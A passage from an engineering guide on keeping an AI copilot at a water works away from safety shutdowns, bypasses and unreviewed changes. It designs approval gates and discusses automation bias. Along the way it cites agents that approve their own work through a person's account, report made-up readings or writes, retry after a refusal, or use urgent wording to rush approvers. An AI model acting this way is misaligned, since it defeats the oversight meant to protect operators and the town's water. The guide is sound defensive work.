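The procedure leaves the PLC out of RUN for perhaps 20 minutes. Six changes a year add up to two hours, or about 0.02 per cent of the time. If the engineer leaves the switch in REM to avoid walking to the cabinet for the next change, the PLC is out of RUN 100 per cent of the time. Efficient Plant's *Security Resides in PLC Run Mode* reports that people routinely leave keys in the program or remote position, though it gives no count.

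Dragos recommends adding a few lines to the PLC's program that read the keyswitch position and trigger an alarm for operators when it leaves RUN. Operators usually know whether anyone has planned maintenance, so they can respond before a download starts. But a malicious or mistaken download can delete the alarm along with the rest of the program. The supervisory system should therefore also warn operators if it stops receiving the switch position, and someone should check the switch itself during routine rounds.

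Unattended sites are harder to protect with a keyswitch. A pumping station an hour's drive away has nobody on site to turn the key, so its owner may leave the switch in REM to allow remote repairs. Such sites may also depend on a cellular connection. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that attackers most commonly targeted water systems through PLCs connected directly to cellular modems.

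The owner can keep the switch in RUN and save up changes for scheduled visits, since few copilot-drafted improvements are urgent. If remote downloads are unavoidable, the site depends on passwords and network rules, and the owner should open the connection only during each change. The copilot should have no access to that connection.

Some controllers have no physical switch, and some do the same job with a software setting, such as the access level on an S7-1500. A copilot may get past this setting if the password is stored on the workstation or an engineer has already entered it. A physical switch usually relies on the controller's firmware, which reads the switch's position and blocks forbidden requests, rather than disconnecting anything. A keyswitch is therefore weaker than a one-way gateway, because a flaw in the firmware could in principle let a forbidden request through.

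Before relying on a keyswitch, an engineer should put a spare controller of the same model and firmware in RUN and try a download, an online edit and a mode change from the copilot's workstation. All three should fail. The test is worth repeating after each firmware update.

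## Keeping safety systems and bypasses out of the copilot's reach

If a harmful program gets into the PLC despite the keyswitch, the independent high-chlorine shutdown can still protect the town. This shutdown is a safety instrumented system (SIS) that may do nothing for years but must act at once when chlorine passes 3.0 mg/L.

IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), part 1 of the international standard IEC 61511, covers how process plants specify, design, install, operate and maintain a safety instrumented system (SIS). HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recognises the standard in its *Discipline guidance* as good practice in the process industry.

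IEC 61511 treats an SIS separately from ordinary control because a plant needs the SIS most when ordinary control has failed. If the PLC ran both the chlorine loop and the shutdown, one fault could open the chlorine valve fully and prevent the shutdown from closing it. The two systems may exchange data only under certain conditions. According to the clauses quoted in Elliott's Schneider Electric white paper, *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, the ordinary control system must not adversely affect any safety function, and operators must not be able to change the SIS program from their screens.

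### How a copilot can raise the risk without touching the SIS

A demand is an occasion when the SIS must act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't. Suppose this probability is 0.005 for the high-chlorine shutdown, or five failures in a thousand demands.

Engineers group these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 runs from 0.01 down to 0.001, and each further level, up to SIL 4, is ten times stricter. The shutdown's 0.005 is in the SIL 2 range. These probabilities mostly reflect parts that wear out or break, so a low one isn't enough to qualify for a level. As Elliott explains, the equipment also needs a matching "systematic capability", a measure of confidence that its makers haven't built mistakes into it.

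The frequency of the hazard, here over-chlorinated water reaching the town, follows from two numbers:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

With 0.1 demands a year, the hazard occurs 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once every 2,000 years. If the copilot's writes raise demands to 0.5 a year, the hazard occurs 0.0025 times a year, or once every 400 years. It becomes five times as frequent even though the safety system is unchanged.

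A copilot that could change the base dose might do this, though one that can only move the residual setpoint between 0.8 and 1.2 mg/L couldn't. Suppose the trim is at its ceiling of 1.5 during a storm and the copilot raises the base dose from 1.4 to 2.4 mg/L. The dose jumps to 2.4 × 1.5 = 3.6 mg/L. If the river clears before the trim has come down, and the water again consumes only 0.4 mg/L, the residual reaches 3.2 mg/L and the shutdown has to act.

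The calculation assumes that a demand is no more likely when the shutdown isn't working. A copilot can easily break this assumption, for instance by misreading the disturbance caused by maintenance and changing the dose. Suppose one in ten of the 0.4 extra demands a year comes while the shutdown is in bypass and certain to fail. Those demands alone cause the hazard 0.04 times a year, which brings the total to about 0.042, or once in 24 years instead of once in 400.

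### Direct routes to close

The owner should make sure that no account, tool or connection available to the copilot reaches any of these:

| Route | What a wrong change could do at the water works |
|---|---|
| Safety logic | The shutdown detects high chlorine but no longer closes the valve |
| Trip limit | A limit of 30 instead of 3.0 mg/L disables the shutdown, and no screen shows a bypass |
| Bypass | The logic ignores the analyser |
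| Override | The chlorine valve stays open after the logic tells it to close |
| Reset | Pumps restart after a trip before anyone has found the cause |
| Safety engineering workstation | Any of the above |

The programming workstation deserves the most attention because it can open all the other routes. The Triton attackers used such a workstation to reach a safety controller. Elliott cites advice from TÜV, a German certification body, that plants should not use the programming workstation for maintenance overrides. A plant that keeps its technicians off the workstation for routine work has no good reason to install a copilot on it.

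### Indirect routes

A copilot can also weaken the shutdown from the office, without any connection to the SIS.

**Suppressed alarms.** The figure of 0.1 demands a year may depend on operators. Suppose chlorine climbs towards the trip limit once a year, and nine times in ten an operator hears the high alarm and stops the rise. If the copilot suppresses the alarm as a nuisance, or tells the operator to ignore it, every rise reaches the shutdown. Demands then increase to one a year, and the hazard rate increases tenfold to 0.005. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* therefore lists the international standard on alarm management beside IEC 61511 as good practice. *Bypassing Safety Controls* (2024), a rule card from the British trade body BFPA, includes alarms among the safety-critical controls that nobody should disable without authorisation.

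Suppose the high-chlorine shutdown trips at night and the operator asks the copilot why. The ordinary analyser shows a normal 1.0 mg/L, so the copilot concludes that the shutdown's analyser is faulty and suggests bypassing it to restore the town's supply. If the ordinary analyser has stuck, an operator who follows this advice will send over-chlorinated water to the town.

**Altered test schedules.** An SIS normally does nothing, so it can fail without anyone noticing, and technicians test it at fixed intervals to find hidden faults. If these faults arise at a rate of 0.01 a year and a yearly test finds them, each lasts six months on average, so the probability that the SIS has failed when it is needed is 0.005. Testing every two years doubles this to 0.01. A copilot that manages work orders in the maintenance system could cause the same delay by repeatedly moving a test to a quieter week.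 The full-assessment part of HSE's *Discipline guidance* calls for major-hazard sites to state their test interval and how they arrived at it. The copilot can print the schedule, but only the person responsible for the calculation should change it.

If the works had saved money by using one analyser for both the PLC and the shutdown system, a copilot that changed the analyser's calibration or signal range could give both false readings.

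A copilot rewarded for output may push a process towards its trip point. Suppose a reactor trips at 150 °C and its temperature normally strays by up to 3 °C. An ordinary swing can cause a trip at a setpoint of 147 °C, whereas at 140 °C it would take an unusual disturbance. Engineers should therefore set the write guard's upper limit far enough below the trip point to leave room for the largest disturbance they expect.

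### What guidance and standards say about AI near safety functions

In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies state that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, partly because AI can give operators false information. That risk also applies to advisory-only copilots. The agencies don't define a safety decision, but a copilot's recommendation to bypass a safety shutdown carries this risk even if a person performs the bypass.

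The most detailed international document on the subject is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. According to the report, established safety standards don't yet deal with AI, and some forbid it. The report also includes an example scheme for sorting AI by how close it is to a safety function. The last column applies the scheme to the water works.

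| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Inside the safety system | A model decides when to close the chlorine valve, or diagnoses faults in the shutdown |
| B | Used only to develop the safety system | A copilot drafts the shutdown's logic |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A copilot changes the base dose |
| D | Outside, and separated and controlled well enough to have no effect | A copilot reads a copy of the historian |

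The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which is the effect in the calculation above.

A second scale, from Class I to Class III, rates how well existing methods can show that the technology is safe. Deep-learning models are likely to be Class II or III. A large language model is probably Class III, because nobody can analyse what its billions of internal numbers do. For Class III at levels A to C, the report identifies no methods that reduce the risk enough. At level D, ordinary safety engineering is sufficient for any class.

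The owner should therefore aim to keep the copilot at level D. A write guard can help by permitting writes only to the setpoint. The copilot then can't push the dose above 2.1 mg/L, or 2.7 mg/L if the storm rule is active, so its writes alone can't trip the high-chlorine shutdown. Write access to the base dose would put the copilot at level C. The scheme is less clear about advice. A copilot with no write access still has an indirect effect if it persuades someone to bypass the shutdown, so an owner shouldn't assume that a read-only copilot is at level D.

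Putting a person in charge doesn't always help. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious autonomous car because they haven't noticed the black ice. Similarly, an operator could bypass a shutdown because they don't understand why it tripped.

Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing a successor series, TS 22440, together, according to BSI, the British standards body. Part 1 will contain requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards body. That part's scope includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that contains AI, as the water works does. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, closed on 11 April 2026. No part appears to have been published, so a vendor that claims compliance with TS 22440 today can only mean compliance with a draft.

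Until then, owners have little to certify a copilot against. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves predictably. AI leaves a gap in that proof, which other arguments have to fill. The guide recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe.

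### Whether a copilot may read safety data

A copilot that could see the shutdown's status could usefully warn the operator that a bypass was overdue. A planned four-hour bypass raises the average probability of failure over a year from 0.005 to about 0.0055. If someone forgets to remove the bypass for a week, the average rises to about 0.024. With 0.1 demands a year, the hazard rate is then 0.0024 a year, nearly as high as the rate with the copilot's extra demands. Under the clauses that Elliott quotes, operators should already be able to see when a protective function is in bypass, so the information isn't secret within the plant.

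There are also good reasons to refuse access. Any connection to the SIS may give an attacker a way in. The data is also sensitive, because someone who knows when the shutdown is off knows when to attack, and an attack timed that way breaks the calculation's assumption of independence. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss safety information if the AI misses it. If the copilot usually reports overdue bypasses, an operator may take the lack of a report to mean that there are none. Even a correct warning can cause trouble if it prompts an operator to remove a bypass while the analyser reads above the trip limit, because the pumps then stop immediately.

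A one-way connection deals with the first of these problems. At the water works, a relay contact in the SIS, wired to an input on the PLC, could open whenever a bypass is active. The contact would signal the bypass to the PLC but couldn't carry commands back to the SIS. The PLC's readings already reach the historian and, through the one-way gateway, the copy that the copilot queries. A broken wire should register as an active bypass, so that a fault doesn't hide one.

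On balance, the copilot may read this signal, as long as the warning doesn't depend on the copilot. A fixed rule in the supervisory system should raise an alarm after four hours. The copilot can then explain the alarm, find the permit and show who asked for the bypass, but it shouldn't tell the operator to remove the bypass. The write guard should use the same signal to refuse all copilot writes during a bypass, which also prevents the worst case in the independence calculation. The risk to confidentiality remains, so a site that expects a determined attacker might reasonably keep bypass status out of the office.

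### Who may authorise a bypass

Suppose a technician has to replace the shutdown's analyser while the works keeps running. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, the rules for bypasses belong in the SIS's requirements specification, and the site adds its own procedure. The procedure at the water works could have five steps, based on the clauses that Elliott quotes:

1. **Request.** The technician states which function needs a bypass, why and for how long.
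2. **Assess.** An engineer checks the hazard analysis. The works may keep running only if other measures reduce the risk enough. Here someone tests the water by hand every ten minutes, and a second person waits at the chlorine valve.
3. **Authorise.** The manager approves those measures and a limit of four hours. As Kenexis, a safety consultancy, puts it, "You cannot leave a device in bypass forever."
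4. **Apply.** The operator unlocks the bypass switch with a key, and the screen shows that the shutdown is off.
5. **Remove.** The technician tests the new analyser. The operator checks that it reads well below 3.0 mg/L, then removes the bypass and records the time.

The copilot should have no authority over bypasses, including the power to extend or remove one. Software that applies a bypass writes to the safety system, and Elliott argues that it should therefore meet the same standard as the function it disables. Nobody can currently show that a language model meets that standard. Bypass authority would also make the protection less independent of the copilot. If a copilot can both change the dose and approve a bypass, one misunderstanding can create a demand on the safety system and remove the protection against it. The copilot may find the right page of the procedure, but it shouldn't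 write the assessment, because a manager woken in the night may sign it without checking it.

The best objection to keeping bypasses out of the copilot's reach is that people already manage them badly. Elliott lists the weaknesses of traditional key switches: anyone can turn them, people bypass the wrong instrument, and nothing records who did it. A copilot could check every bypass request against the procedure at any hour. If it could only refuse requests, it would seem unable to do harm, since a refusal leaves the protection on.

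But a wrong refusal can delay the repair of a failing analyser or keep the town without water. Technicians who don't trust the refusals may fit a temporary wire across the contacts, which won't show on any screen. Fixed software can also do most of what the objection asks for. Elliott describes a certified product, sold by his own company, that records each bypass, reminds the next shift about it and prevents its removal while the process is in a trip condition. The copilot would then only have to judge whether the other measures are adequate on an unusual night, which is the hardest part to test. A timer and an alarm would fix more of the problem with tracking bypasses on paper than a copilot would.

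## Designing human approval of proposed changes

The copilot has no authority over bypasses, but it can propose new setpoints or program code. The water works needs an approval gate for these proposals, where each one waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The gate protects the plant only if that person can tell a good change from a bad one and has time to do so.

### Which changes need approval

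*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting an agent's requests in three stages. Fixed rules refuse forbidden actions, other rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on whatever is left. Risk depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. The water works could sort its changes like this:

| Proposed change | Gate | Who approves | When the approval lapses |
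|---|---|---|---|
| Read data or draft a note (tiers 0 and 1) | None | – | – |
| Edit an offline project (tier 2) | None for the edit, but a review before any download | Control engineer | After any further edit |
| Raise the residual setpoint within its limits (tier 3) | Every write | Operator on shift | After 10 minutes |
| Lower that setpoint, or change tuning, modes or alarm limits (tier 4) | Every change | Operator for modes, control engineer for the rest | After 10 minutes |
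| Download logic (tier 5) | Written change procedure, and a person does the download | Control engineer and operator, plus the manager for complex changes | At the end of the planned work |
| Change or bypass a safety function | Always refused | Nobody | – |

The last row has no gate because an approval button would leave the bypass one careless click away.

Process plants already have a procedure for the more serious rows, called management of change. In the US, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the workplace safety regulator, requires it where a plant holds listed chemicals above set quantities. Before any change other than a like-for-like replacement, the employer must address five points. For the storm rule that the copilot drafted, the answers might be:

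1. **Technical basis.** The trim reaches its ceiling once the water consumes more than 1.1 mg/L of chlorine.
2. **Effect on safety and health.** If a storm ends suddenly, the residual can reach 2.3 mg/L for at least ten minutes.
3. **Changes to operating procedures.** Operators learn what to do when the rule switches on.
4. **Time period.** The rule runs on trial until the end of the storm season.
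5. **Authorisation.** The control engineer and the manager sign.

In its guidance on the rule, OSHA says operators need the freedom to adjust a process within its established limits, but any operation outside them needs written approval. Program revisions and changes to alarms also count as changes. A setpoint of 1.05 mg/L is therefore ordinary operation, but raising the write guard's upper limit from 1.2 to 1.4 needs the full procedure, as does giving the copilot write access. CISA advises sending AI recommendations through the existing change process, so the copilot's draft goes on the same form as an engineer's and gets no quicker route.

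### Who may approve

OSHA considers a checklist reviewed by one authorised person sufficient for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

A second approver helps only if the two review each change independently. If each misses one bad change in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one in a hundred. If both rely on the copilot's summary, they may miss the same bad changes, and the second approver will catch few that the first missed.

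At night the operator may ask the copilot for more chlorine and then approve the change it proposes. This is acceptable for a small increase because the operator could type 1.05 at the control screen anyway. The operator then uses the approval gate only to check that the proposed change matches the instruction. From tier 4 upwards, the person who asked for a change shouldn't be its only approver. If nobody else is on site, the change waits until morning.

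An agent can also approve its own work through a person's account. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a financial technology company's code repository, where a change needed a colleague's approval before joining the main program. In 71 cases an agent had submitted that approval through a person's account, and the platform recorded it the same way as the person's own. The approve button at the water works should therefore be on a screen that the copilot can't operate, and should require the approver's badge or password each time.

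Approvers also need the skills to judge the changes they review. CISA warns that plant staff may misinterpret AI outputs and take the wrong action. An operator who can judge a chlorine trend may be unable to read PLC code, so the gate should send each type of change to people trained to review it. It should also have a "refer" button, because someone who can only accept or reject may accept a change they don't understand.

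### What the approver sees

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some agents ask little more than "Allow this action?", so users have to guess what they are approving. Other agents show the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them.

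For a change to the residual setpoint, the screen could show:

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Residual setpoint from 1.00 to 1.05 mg/L | The command itself |
| Independent readings | Residual 1.0 mg/L, flow 500 m³/h, chlorine feed 700 g/h, all at 14:02; hand-tested sample 1.0 mg/L at 13:30 | PLC and laboratory log |
| Limits | Range 0.8 to 1.2 mg/L; 0.05 of the 24-hour allowance left after this write | Write guard |
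| Predicted effect | Feed rises to 725 g/h; farthest streets go from 0.30 to 0.35 mg/L | Fixed calculation |
| How to undo it | Set 1.00 again; water already dosed still reaches the town | Engineers' note |
| Copilot's reason | Sample from the farthest street was 0.30 mg/L at 11:00 | Copilot, with a link to the sample |

Only the last row comes from the copilot. The gate's own software should fetch the readings, because agents sometimes report made-up values and writes that never happened. The software should also write the description of the change, based on the command it will send. Otherwise the copilot could write "raise the chlorine slightly" above a command that lowers it.

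The hand-tested sample is there in case the analyser itself is wrong. CISA likewise recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses.

Urgent wording can rush an approver's decision. A message such as "Approve now to prevent contamination" may come from a mistaken model or from text an attacker put in a maintenance note. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming agent. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software that approves the agent's actions doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the explanations can't influence the decision. A human approver needs the copilot's reason, but the screen can show it last, labeled as the copilot's. The approval gate should calculate the urgency itself, for example as "low alarm in about 25 minutes at the present rate". In a real emergency, the operator can act at the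 control screen without waiting for the copilot.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "modify" button beside "approve" and "reject". If the operator changes a proposed value from 1.05 to 1.03, the gate should treat this as a new request and send it through the write guard again.

For logic, the screen should show the same comparison of the old and new programs that the control engineer makes before a download, with any difference outside the storm rule highlighted. The test results should appear beside it, including failures and untested cases. The test equipment should supply these results along with a fingerprint of the tested file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint doesn't match the draft's, the results belong to another version.

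Some evidence suggests that comparisons help. In a survey of 202 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people who reviewed an agent's code carefully were about as likely as others to approve its requested actions without scrutiny. Those who inspected line-by-line comparisons were less likely to do so, possibly because the comparisons gave them something concrete to check.

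### How long an approval lasts

An approver judges one change in one situation, so the approval shouldn't carry over to a different change or situation. Anthropic found that its automated check often recognised a dangerous action but let it through because the user had agreed to something similar earlier. *Who Approved This?* examined a repository in which six changes went ahead on outdated human approvals.

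Suppose a technician needs half an hour to clean the chlorine analyser. The copilot requests the tested "prepare for analyser maintenance" playbook, which switches the chlorine valve to manual and holds the feed at the rate stated in the request.

| Time | Event | Water flow | Chlorine feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The operator approves "manual, 700 g/h" | 500 m³/h | 700 g/h |
| 10:10 | The inflow doubles, and the PLC doubles the feed | 1,000 m³/h | 1,400 g/h |
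| 10:15 | The technician is ready, and the software sends the command | 1,000 m³/h | 700 g/h |

The command matches what the operator approved, and 700 g/h is a normal feed rate. But the dose is now only 0.7 mg/L, and the water consumes 0.4 mg/L, leaving a residual of 0.3 mg/L. The low-chlorine alarm can't sound because the technician is cleaning its analyser. Unless the works' new low-chlorine protection has its own analyser, 500 cubic metres of under-dosed water flow towards the town in half an hour.

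To prevent this, the gate should store conditions with the approval:

- **Exact change.** Valve to manual at 700 g/h, once.
- **Plant state.** Flow between 450 and 550 m³/h, valve in automatic, storm rule off and no safety bypass active.
- **Expiry.** 10:10.

The write guard checks all three immediately before the write. At 10:15 it blocks the write because the approval has expired and the flow is out of range. The operator then gets a new request that shows the current flow.

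The works needs both the time limit and the state check. If the inflow had doubled at 10:05 and the technician had been ready at 10:07, the approval would still have been within the time limit, and only the state check would have stopped the command. The time limit covers changes nobody thought to list, such as a new chemical in the river.

Engineers can calculate the permitted range of flow from its effect on the residual. With the feed held at 700 g/h, the residual would be about 1.16 mg/L at a flow of 450 and 0.87 mg/L at 550, and both are acceptable. If the range were much narrower, ordinary fluctuations would cancel approvals, and operators would have to approve the same change repeatedly.

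Checks made before the write cannot protect against the inflow doubling at 10:16, so the playbook also needs an alarm that sounds if the flow leaves the range while the valve is in manual mode.

Work permits follow the same principle. Under the OSHA rule, a permit for welding near a hazardous process must give the authorised dates and identify the object to be worked on, so a welder can't use it on other dates or on a different pipe.

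A temporary change also needs an end time. OSHA says temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody monitors a time limit. If the operator approves a setpoint of 1.05 mg/L until 18:00, the screen should remind the next shift to restore it to 1.00 mg/L. The software shouldn't restore it without approval, because lowering the setpoint is also a write and conditions may have changed since the operator approved the increase.

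### When nobody answers

If nobody answers an approval request, the plant should stay as it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause in this case and that the screen make clear in advance that it will. At the water works, the operator could get a reminder by radio after five minutes, and the request could lapse after 15.

If a process can't safely wait for the operator to approve a change, the works needs a tested rule in the PLC, like the one for storms, or a second person on duty. Letting the copilot make a change because the operator hasn't responded would give it the most freedom when the operator is busiest.

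A rejection should also stay in effect for a while. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that developers design agents to look for another route after a refusal. If the operator rejects 1.05, the copilot might propose 1.03 and then 1.05 again. The gate could block further increases to that setpoint for an hour unless the operator requests one.

### Single changes, plans and vetoes

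Approving every action separately gives the operator the most control over each step but can hide the steps' combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this weakness. At the water works, it would let an operator approve a lower threshold for the low-chlorine alarm and a valve in manual mode without seeing what the two do together. The approval screen should therefore also show the plant's expected state after the change, taking other recent changes into account.

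With plan approval, the operator judges a whole sequence at once. The plan has to list every value, the order of the steps and the conditions for stopping, and any departure from it cancels the approval. The write guard still checks each step. Users seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. They may reject some plans because of taste, so this doesn't prove they are better at finding dangerous steps.

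A plan can also bundle a sensible change with others. For example, a single copilot request might raise the residual setpoint to 1.05 and the high alarm from 1.5 to 2.0. An operator who wants the setpoint change may barely notice the alarm change. The gate should split such requests into separate decisions unless engineers have tested the combination as a playbook.

Under approval by exception, the copilot announces a change and makes it unless someone objects within a veto period. This saves the most work, but a lack of objection may only mean that the operator was away. If the veto period is ten minutes and the operator is away for 40, the copilot makes the change without anyone having checked it. The plant should use this method only for changes it would let the copilot make without approval.

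Programmers often move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code proceed without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting is less effective at the water works, because the analyser takes ten minutes to show a mistake and nobody can recall the water.

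### How often people approve what agents ask

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, then put the figure at 97 per cent in August 2026. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

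Anthropic was arguing for replacing prompts with its own software, and the testers weren't working on projects of their own, so they had less to lose than an operator would. Other research has found similar behavior. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that, over 11,429 reviews of agents' code, 400 regular reviewers came to approve more and scrutinize less, although improving code could explain part of the rise in approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent approve everything, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

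None of these figures comes from a control room, but they suggest that an owner shouldn't count on an operator to catch a dangerous request among dozens of routine ones. Fixed checks should catch what they can first. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, so its results aren't a case for removing the operator.

### How many requests one operator can judge

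If an operator gets 12 approval requests an hour and needs four minutes to judge each one, approvals take 48 minutes of every hour. That leaves 12 minutes for alarms, phone calls and the rest of the plant.

Requests also don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the operator does nothing else, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

average wait = time per request × busy share ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

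If each request takes four minutes to review, 12 requests an hour keep the operator busy 80 per cent of the time, and the average wait is 4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 8 minutes. Halving the number of requests to six an hour cuts the wait by five-sixths, to about 1.3 minutes. Under the heavier load, the operator can clear the queue only by spending less than four minutes on each request.

Guidance on alarms offers a rough yardstick for how many proposed changes an operator can review. According to Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers*, the main publications on alarms (EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) give 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on the same publications but treats 12 an hour as sub-optimal. It sets a target of about six, on the grounds that an operator needs about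 ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover.

*Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that only about a third of 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants met that target in normal operation. Overload can lead operators to ignore alarms. At an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, or about 13 to 17 an hour, according to HPOG's briefing note *Alarm handling*.

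This is only an analogy, because an alarm reports a problem that needs a response, while a request can usually wait or lapse safely. A request may also take more thought, since the operator has to judge the proposal as well as the state of the plant. The alarm targets come largely from companies' experience with large, centralised control rooms and don't allow for approval requests on top of alarms, so a plant that already has six alarms an hour has no room for 12 requests as well.

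The easiest way to reduce the operator's load is to run the write guard before the approval gate as well as after it. Only two of the eight requests in the guard's example log passed, so the operator would have seen just those two. The guard's 30-minute wait between writes also limits the residual setpoint to about two approvals an hour, or eight minutes of work. The works could limit the copilot to two requests an hour in total. If the copilot keeps exceeding that limit, the control engineer should find out why before anyone speeds up approval.

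## Checking whether operators still judge the advice they accept

An operator at the water works who gets only two approval requests an hour has time to judge each one, but may still accept them all without looking. If operators carry out nearly every recommendation without checking it independently, the copilot determines what the plant does even though it has no write access.

High acceptance alone doesn't show that operators have stopped judging the advice, because the advice may be good. The test is whether they would reject bad advice. Suppose the copilot recommends raising the residual setpoint from 1.00 to 1.05 mg/L because samples from the farthest streets are low. An operator who has seen the samples might have chosen 1.05 anyway, and would then still be making the decision. But an operator who would also have accepted 0.95 with an equally fluent explanation is leaving the decision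 to the copilot.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Suppose the copilot makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Three teams of operators each reject 20:

| Team | Wrong recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations carried out | Acceptance rate | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| B | 5 | 15 | 98% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 20 | 98% | 0% |

All three teams have the same acceptance rate, although team A catches every error and team C catches none. Team B rejects 20 recommendations, of which 15 are good and 5 are wrong, and accepts another 15 wrong ones. It does exercise some judgement, since rejecting 20 recommendations at random would catch fewer than one wrong one on average.

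The works can't fill in this table from its ordinary records. Those records show which recommendations the operators rejected, but they don't distinguish a good recommendation from a wrong one that nobody noticed, unless the wrong one caused visible trouble.

Good advice can also matter more than careful checking. If a better copilot made only five errors in 1,000 and nobody checked its advice, five wrong changes would reach the plant, compared with team B's 15. An owner could reasonably prefer the unchecked copilot, as long as it stayed that good. But if a software update or a drifting analyser raised the number of errors to 50, all 50 would reach the plant, whereas a team that caught nine in ten would let through five. The operator's check is therefore most useful when the copilot has just become worse, which the past acceptance rate does not predict.

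### Automation bias and the classic experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by lowering the chlorine setpoint when samples show that the water needs more chlorine. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. An approval gate can catch only errors of commission, because the copilot makes no request about a problem it hasn't detected.

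*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty undergraduates performed simulated flight tasks, such as tracking a target and responding when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told the participants that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

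| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall, but they missed about 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for those without it. They also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. A plant owner can't judge such an aid by overall performance alone, because its value also depends on how much harm the new errors do.

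On average, the students thought about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94 per cent were. Their general doubt about the aid did not make them check individual instructions. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka's participants were students, who had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it had experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake. Experienced operators would therefore probably follow wrong instructions less often than Skitka's students did.

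Expertise does not remove the problem, however. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which pilots working in pairs also showed automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that both novices and experts become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A night operator watching the whole site has such competing tasks.

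### Studies in simulated control rooms

The closest experiment to the copilot's case used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, recruited 48 volunteers, mostly students, many of them studying chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures for handling alarms, and 25 also had an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. For instance, when an automatic pressure control failed, the aid recommended switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

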